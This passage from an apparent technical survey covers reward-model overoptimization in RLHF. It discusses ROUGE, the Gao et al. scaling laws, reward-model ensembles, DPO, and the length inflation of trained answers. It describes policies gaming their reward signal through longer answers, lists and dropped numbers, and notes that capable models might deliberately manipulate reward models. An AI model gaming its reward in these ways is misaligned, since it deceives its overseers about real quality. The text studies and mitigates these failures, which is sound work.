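Stiennon and colleagues also compared a learned reward with one designed by people, ROUGE. ROUGE is a family of formulas that score a summary by how many words or word sequences it shares with a human-written reference summary. Researchers had used it for years to evaluate and train summarizers. It has no learned parameters and does not predict raters' judgments, so it cannot have reward-model error in the sense used here. However, it can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference, or a high score to a bad one that uses the same words.

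For this test, the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the same supervised model, picked the highest-scoring one (best-of-*n* sampling), and asked raters to compare it with the human-written summary. They did this once with ROUGE as the score and again with each of three reward models. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so the comparison is fair even though ROUGE counts shared words and a reward model gives a number with no natural unit.

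Selecting for ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then declined much faster. Paulus, Xiong and Socher had already concluded that training on a single metric such as ROUGE can make a summarizer worse, in a 2017 paper that Ziegler and colleagues quote.

The peak was lower because ROUGE was a worse guide to raters' preferences to begin with. On pairs of summaries from supervised models, its higher score went to the one raters preferred about 57% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, it did no better than guessing (50%), while the larger reward model's accuracy was still 62%. ROUGE's formula also imposes a ceiling, because a summary that matched the reference word for word would get a perfect score, but raters could only call it equal to the reference. The best RLHF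 policies were already beating the references.

This experiment helps test whether one mechanism explains these failures because it held so much constant. CoastRunners and Montezuma's Revenge differ in the game, the agent and the kind of score, so their failures could resemble each other for many reasons. Here the task, starting model, selection method and raters were the same, and only the grader changed. Both a hand-written formula and a learned model of human judgement can be optimized past the point where higher scores mean better summaries. This is good evidence for the *same pressure* across the first two periods, and it means that overoptimization does not depend on anything specific to neural networks that predict preferences. Later work replaced these few curves with fitted equations.

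ROUGE and the reward model failed for different reasons. ROUGE calculated exactly what its designers had specified, like the scoring rule in CoastRunners, but word overlap leaves out most of what makes a summary good. The reward model made poor predictions about summaries that no rater had compared. More comparisons would not change what ROUGE counts, but they do improve the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

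## Measuring how far a reward model can be optimized, 2022 onwards

The 2020 summarization study found that human preference rose and then fell, but it plotted only a few points on that curve because each one required many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which let them measure far more policies and fit equations to the curve.

### A large reward model in place of the raters

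The experiments used the setting of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to follow written instructions. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labelers, and its score served as the gold reward. A policy generated pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the reply with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% for testing.

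They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They used reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling to optimize a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one frozen proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold model serves the same purpose as the synthetic rater in the Atari experiments, so rater error cannot explain a fall in the gold reward. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy scored zero on average, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

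### Two equations

Both equations use $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n*, the average gold reward was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

α and β come from fitting the curve, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which often has the same symbol.

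A short calculation by Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, explains why the square root appears. Suppose we make each reply more or less likely in proportion to $e^{tr}$, where *r* is its proxy score and *t* is small. Average quality then rises by about *t* times the covariance between score and quality, while the KL divergence is about $t^2/2$ times the variance of the scores. Eliminating *t* gives

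$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}} \times \text{correlation} \times \text{standard deviation of quality}.$$

If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats improves quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. Quadrupling the divergence only doubles the gain. The next term in the calculation is proportional to KL, so for small divergences the formula has the same form as the best-of-*n* equation.

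For best-of-*n*, the slope of the gold reward curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the peak's $d$ and four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times the peak's $d$ and 7.4 times its KL.

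With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, where the replies are 1.25 standard deviations better than at the start. It returns to zero at *d* = 5, or 25 nats. Best-of-*n* needs about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach the peak and would need about 200 billion to reach zero again. Reinforcement learning can easily reach 25 nats, and the most heavily optimized summarization policy of 2020 went much further.

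Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* equation after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, or 5.9 nats. They then extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000, or 10.0 nats, and the equation predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning equation was tested less rigorously. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen whole curves when they chose its form. It also can't be right near the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra fitted parameter.

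They found no satisfactory equation for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*. In ordinary RLHF, a developer sees only this one of the two curves during training.

### What changed the curves

Optimizing against larger reward models produced higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. With the policy and the data held fixed, α and β for best-of-*n* changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. These trends can be used to predict the peak gold reward for a reward model of a given size.

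More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and training on the same comparisons repeatedly did not fix this. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.693 per comparison. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

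Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. Later results make it doubtful as a general rule. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and similarly accurate reward models led to policies of different quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Pairs of these models built on separately pretrained language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best.

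The larger policy did not exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one did. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the replies and to overoptimize them. Best-of-*n* only picks among replies from the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning updates the policy produced by the previous step. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward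 against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty, which developers commonly use against reward hacking, made no measurable difference in these experiments to the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A policy trained with the penalty followed the same curve but stopped sooner, as if the researchers had ended training early. It also had a higher proxy reward for the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

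### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of several ways this can happen.

In the simplest, *regressional Goodhart*, the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing the reply with the highest proxy reward then partly selects for lucky noise. If both parts follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected gold reward is

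$$\text{expected gold} = \text{proxy} \times \frac{\text{variance of gold}}{\text{variance of gold} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

When the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, a reply with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and a reply with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. This noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but never makes it fall, so Gao and colleagues connect the noise with α, the initial slope.

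They attribute the fall mostly to a different effect, *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization pushes the policy toward replies unlike any in the reward model's training data, where proxy reward tracks gold reward less closely. On this reading, β measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar text, and it shrinks in larger models because they are more robust. The summaries from 2020 that turned into misspelled pleas for help fit this account. It is still an interpretation, because the experiments did not separate the two effects. Heavy-tailed noise, the case that *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyses, would also break the assumptions behind the formula above.

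The distinction affects what fresh feedback can achieve. Suppose the developers divide a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The new rounds add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward and leave the α term unchanged, so fresh comparisons would repair the failures on unfamiliar text but not the loss caused by ordinary noise. The formula also implies that the policy could move *k* times as far before its gold reward peaks and gain *k* times as much, which can't continue forever. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, but they did not test it. The direction of the predicted effect at least agrees with the Atari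 results, where a few new comparisons per round kept exploits from lasting.

### What the gold reward leaves out

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reply that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top reply out of 100 was a sentence about swirling tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, a typical case of overoptimization. But the top reply out of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

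The gold model was wrong about the riddle, and its mistake appears as an improvement in the experiment's results. A result from a single prompt is much noisier than the averages used to fit the equations, but this one shows why leaving out rater error matters. A policy's quality by the designers' standards could peak earlier than the equations predict, or never rise at all.

Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating their curves to more capable policies. Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, a possibility that Manheim and Garrabrant classify as *adversarial Goodhart*. The curves may no longer hold if later models can do so.

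It is also uncertain how well a reward model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues' gold model acted as a single rater with no randomness. It also had the same architecture as the proxies, which may make it easier to imitate than a group of human raters. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a single rater simulated by GPT-4 agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (66%), but training on its choices gave qualitatively different overoptimization results from training on human feedback. To reproduce the human results, the team used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of their choices at random.

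Human ratings support the equations only close to the starting point. Choi and colleagues used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories, each rated by several people. They estimated their two coefficients on 30% of the texts, then predicted how much the average human rating of the other 70% would rise if they gave high-scoring texts more weight. At 0.10 nats, the largest distance in their main tests, including the second term cut the prediction error by 8% to 44%, depending on the collection. That distance is smaller than the 0.19 nats that best-of-2 moves a policy. The ratings confirm that the gain starts to slow early on, but Choi and colleagues caution that this doesn't predict a later fall.

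### Using several reward models at once

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, in a version of the gold-model experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. They trained five copies of each proxy on the same comparisons, but in different orders and with different initial random weights in the final layer. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

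They combined the five scores in three ways. *Mean optimization* uses the average, and *worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average, which lowers the score of replies on which the models disagree.

Suppose that four of five reward models score a reply at 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it at 6, while all five score a second reply at 1.5. The first reply has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, so mean optimization wrongly picks it. Its lowest score is 1, against 1.5 for the second reply, so worst-case optimization picks the second. Uncertainty weighting also picks the second, because the first reply's scores have a variance of 4, and subtracting half of that from the average lowers its score to 0, while the second reply has no variance and stays at 1.5.

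Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models using best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 samples. They saw no overoptimization when they combined the models' scores with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

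Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which greatly reduced performance. This is roughly what we would expect if a KL penalty mainly stops the policy early.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human comparisons. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained language model would be too similar, so they pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds. An ensemble built from all five did better than one built from five versions of the same model. On Reddit summaries, when the first ensemble was used to select the best of 64 outputs, a larger reward model scored the selected output higher than the starting policy's 90%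 of the time. The figure was 87% for the second ensemble and 85% for a single reward model.

Some exploits still got past every ensemble. Besides the copying in Reddit summaries, policies trained to be helpful assistants began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so the raters had shown no particular preference for them. Policies trained against the ensemble, or against three of the five reward models, gave lists in about half of their answers. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because leaving numbers out avoided getting them wrong.

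Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well in borderline cases but tend to underestimate it far from their training data. Optimization can lead the policy to produce text that all the reward models score wrongly in the same direction. They suggest that future methods should directly measure how far a reply is from the human comparison data, since agreement between the models doesn't guarantee an accurate score far from that data.

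Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem in a formula. Suppose that *J* reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation ρ with one another. The variance of the error in their average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors leaves 20% of a single model's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging leaves 60%, and even an unlimited number of models would leave 50%. The expected disagreement among the models is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$, which shrinks as the correlation $\rho$ rises, so a penalty on disagreement has the least effect when the models share most of their errors.

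Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every reward model gave lists one point too many, the scores would look exactly the same as if lists really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human comparisons or a program that can check the answer. New comparisons might well have worked in the case of the lists, since the original raters had not favoured lists.

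### The same curve without a separate reward model

Since 2023, many developers have trained language models directly on human comparisons with methods such as *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO uses the policy itself as the reward model, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. A reply's score is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since the start of training. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the raters' choices.

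Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same curve for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, even though these methods have no frozen reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization comparisons and varied how strongly each method held the policy to its starting point. The gold reward was the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones.

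As the policies moved further from their starting point, that share rose and then fell. Policies with weak constraints did best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons and got worse over the rest. The reinforcement-learning equation fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* equation, fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the share rises and then falls, but it gives little reason to prefer the reinforcement-learning equation or the best-of-*n* one.

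Among models trained with DPO, the smallest overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest were less prone to it. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the reward model mattered a great deal, but the size of the policy hardly mattered. The two results may be consistent, because in DPO one network serves as both policy and reward model.

Despite the similar curves, Rafailov and colleagues think the cause may be different in DPO than in RLHF. In RLHF, the policy generates new text during training, and the reward model may overrate it. In DPO, nothing scores new text, and the comparisons only constrain the replies that appear in them, so the policy can fit them while moving probability to replies that nobody has compared.

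Their simplest example has three possible replies. One rater prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. DPO's objective only requires these two replies to be equally likely. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets that requirement, and so can one that almost always writes the third reply, which neither rater judged. The researchers also trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task, and all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

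Best-of-*n*, reinforcement learning and DPO all produce a curve that rises and then falls, but this is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it first appears, because only the first two search for outputs that a separate reward model overrates. All three involve a limited set of comparisons and a policy that moves beyond what those comparisons cover.

### How the gain depends on the number of comparisons

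Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The argument starts from a simple model in which reply quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* replies and gives no information about any others. Even perfect use of the comparisons could do no better than picking the best of those 2*M* replies. The best of *N* random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of *M*.

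The KL budget sets a separate limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much data there is. If only a fraction *p* of all replies would suit a given prompt, the two limits together give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of this bound, even when the labels are noisy. They conclude that developers should increase the KL budget in step with log(*pM*), since a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

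In the proof, the gold reward levels off and does not fall when the policy goes over the budget. The proxy there is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so it gives an average score to any reply the comparisons provide no information about, and optimization does not push the policy towards such replies. Real reward models give some unfamiliar replies very high scores, which makes the gold reward fall instead of levelling off. The result supports the view that β reflects errors on unfamiliar text, and that scarce data alone would only limit the gain.

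The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 replies per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward reached. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for *M*.

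A line in log *M* explained 99.0%, however, and for the smallest proxy it was statistically indistinguishable from the proposed rule. With noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule had a statistically significant advantage only for the larger proxies with clean labels. The safer conclusion is that returns diminish steeply. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

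Aouad and colleagues chose among replies that a fixed model had already written, or reweighted those replies to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy or collect human judgements, and they name both as next steps. Actual reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same improvement, so a KL budget in nats that suits best-of-*n* could be far too small for a policy in training.

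## Why trained models wrote longer answers

Policies trained with RLHF very often raised their reward-model scores by writing longer answers. Overoptimization curves don't show this, because they measure how much quality a policy loses and not how it raises its score. Raters somewhat preferred the longer answers among those they compared, and the reward models learned to score longer answers higher in general. Policies then lengthened their answers beyond the range in which raters had preferred longer ones. Several early RLHF projects reported that answers grew longer, but most treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm.

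### A mild bias in the summarization study

To limit the influence of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they capped summaries at 48 tokens. Even within that range, their policies learned to write longer summaries than people had.

To estimate how much the extra length helped, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the winner of a comparison from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero estimates how often a policy would win if both summaries were equally long. With this correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model. The correction may remove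 too much, because a longer summary can also cover more of the post, and RLHF had improved coverage more than any other quality of the summaries.

The reward model had its own bias towards longer summaries, which showed up only when the improved version of a summary was shorter than the original. Raters improved existing summaries with small edits, and the researchers checked whether other raters and the reward model favoured the edited versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, the other raters preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (An appendix gives a smaller gap, 76.2% against 66.0%.) When an edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost equal, at 88.6% for raters and 89.2% for the reward model.

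The reward model also slightly exaggerated the raters' general preference for longer summaries. In pairs of summaries from the larger supervised model, raters chose the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. In pairs from the smaller supervised model, both figures were about 54%.

### Three datasets with room to grow

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks with looser limits on length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer treated as the preferred one. In RLCD, no person judged the pairs. A language model wrote both replies to each message, and for one of them it was instructed, for example, to be unhelpful.

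| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward in each bin before and after training. Suppose that, both before and after training, answers of 100 to 119 tokens score 0.2 and answers of 200 to 219 tokens score 0.8. A policy that moves all its answers from the first bin to the second gains 0.6 without getting better at either length. On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from this kind of shift to longer answers.

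The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a stronger KL penalty, which limited the growth in length, and the share rose only to 15%. Stack had the highest share, probably because its answers were already close to the length limit when training began.

The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, even though raters chose the longer answer only 56% of the time. If a reward model learns little besides length, its scores will track length closely even when length only weakly predicts the raters' choices. The WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little else. It agreed with the raters on 61.5% of test pairs, while always picking the longer answer would have been right about 56% of the time.

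Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from those pairs. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the preferred answer was longer. When it confidently ranked a pair wrongly, it had nearly always given the longer answer the higher score.

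Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly among the longest. A reward model that scores longer answers higher without limit, the example Gao and colleagues gave, is therefore an extreme case. But a policy that starts with short answers begins in the range where the predicted score rises fastest with length.

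### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next trained policies without any reward model. They used the reward

$$1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and *L* is a target, so the reward is highest at the target length and ignores what the answer says. For comparison, they also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The simulated raters from AlpacaFarm then compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the starting model. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

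| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as reward models fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated raters may favour long answers. But that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers were longer than the answers from the length reward, yet they did little or no better than ordinary answers.

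They hypothesize that the KL penalty led the policy to write more descriptive answers because it discourages repetition, which is otherwise the easiest way to reach a target length. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew longer and won less often.

### When a longer answer is a better one

If a policy can improve its answers by aiming for a length, some of the growth in RLHF may be a real improvement rather than exploitation. The summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues offers some support for this. Their larger Reddit policy wrote summaries of news articles that averaged only 175 characters, and ratings were 0.87 points higher on the seven-point scale for each additional 100 characters. Length also explains most of the raters' preference for an article's first three sentences over the news sites' highlights. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, and the researchers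 estimated that the rating gap would shrink from 0.69 points to 0.14 at equal length.

People also differ in how long they want answers to be. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation. The weight people give to length therefore looks more like a preference than a careless shortcut, and a reward model that scores an answer the same way for everyone can't satisfy both those who want shorter answers and those who want longer ones. But half the answers had 57 words or fewer, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether people want answers of a thousand words.

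Raters can also favour length where it doesn't serve the designers' purpose. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to be lower in safety-critical quality. If the designers want safe medical advice, this preference is a rater error.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by varying it while keeping an answer's correctness fixed. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they took a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. A language model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. The researchers measured how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the expansion.

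An older reward model did no better than chance at scoring the short version above a wrong answer, but did much better with the long version. Since both versions were correct, it was rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer reward models made the opposite error and did worse with the long version. Scoring the long version below a wrong answer is a mistake, but scoring it below the short version isn't necessarily one, since a reader might reasonably dislike 477 words on a school problem.

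This test shows that a reward model is biased, but not whether a policy needed the extra length to improve. Answering that requires a training run that reaches the same quality without the answers getting longer.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues first tried changing the reinforcement learning. They tripled the strength of the KL penalty, excluded answers over a length limit from training, subtracted a penalty for length, and rescaled the rewards by their running average and spread. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and simulated raters scored the shorter answers about as highly as those from standard RLHF. On the other two datasets, rescaling made the answers worse. Excluding long answers and penalizing length often stopped the reward from rising at all. In every successful run, the answers were still longer than before RLHF.

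Changing the comparison data worked better on some datasets. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and its answers beat those of standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, balancing the data left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance in the data could not have been the only cause of that correlation.

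They also added pairs in which an answer to the question asked is preferred to a random answer to a different question, so length doesn't help tell the two apart. This lowered the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets without making the reward models less accurate, but the trained policies did better than standard RLHF only on Stack.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to keep a reward model from learning about length by having a second model learn it instead. They trained a large reward model together with a much smaller one and multiplied their outputs to predict the raters' choices. They added noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the meaning of the text, so length was one of the few features it could still use. This reduced the pressure on the larger model to learn about length, and the researchers used only that model to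 train the policy.

In one experiment, this made answers 15% shorter than under ordinary RLHF, but still longer than before training. Human raters favoured the new policy by 57 points to 43, with ties split evenly. In a separate test on Reddit summaries, removing the KL penalty from ordinary RLHF made the summaries more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

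A length penalty can also make a model more confident and, on some questions, less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty for each token. At the strongest setting, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without the penalty, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. RLHF without the penalty caused neither change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway.

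Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the test has access to the true reward. The same corrected reward can push different starting policies in different directions, and the direction for a given policy cannot be determined from the fixed answers. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs of policies optimized against the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included enough evidence to show that the correction worked.

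### Keeping the gains without the length

Subtracting a length penalty has another weakness. A policy gains just as much from shortening a bad answer as from shortening a good one, so it can profit from writing very short answers whatever their quality. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, divide the reward instead. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward becomes

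$$\text{rescaled reward} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}},$$

where *R* is the original reward, between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length. They set α to 0.33. Cutting an answer from the average length to half of it then raises the reward by about 0.10 if *R* is 0.9, but by only 0.01 if *R* is 0.1. Doubling an answer from the average length pays only if it raises *R* by more than a quarter.

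Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with and without rescaling the reward. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers, standard training raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6 and the average answer length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the rescaled reward, the score reached 92.8 and the average answer had 1,178 tokens. Both runs used the same starting model and reward model, so answers did not need to double in length for the judged score to improve.

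Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B show that the extra length could also do harm. After standard training, its score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as the answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. With the rescaled reward, both scores rose, to 85.9 and 44.1. These comparisons cover only judged quality and length, so they don't show whether rescaling the reward had side effects on confidence or factual accuracy.

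The reward model in these runs was also one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. Its developers had curated its training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, but standard training against it still doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. The curation evidently left some incentive to write long answers in conversation.

### Longer answers under verifiable rewards

Answers can grow longer without a policy exploiting errors in a reward model. In one of Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a program checked the final answers. Standard training lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to one set of problems from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, with accuracy unchanged at 92.1%. The rescaled reward cut them to 1,764 tokens and raised accuracy to 94.0%. On a harder set of competition problems, standard training shortened the solutions from 13,213 tokens to 11,079 and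 raised accuracy.

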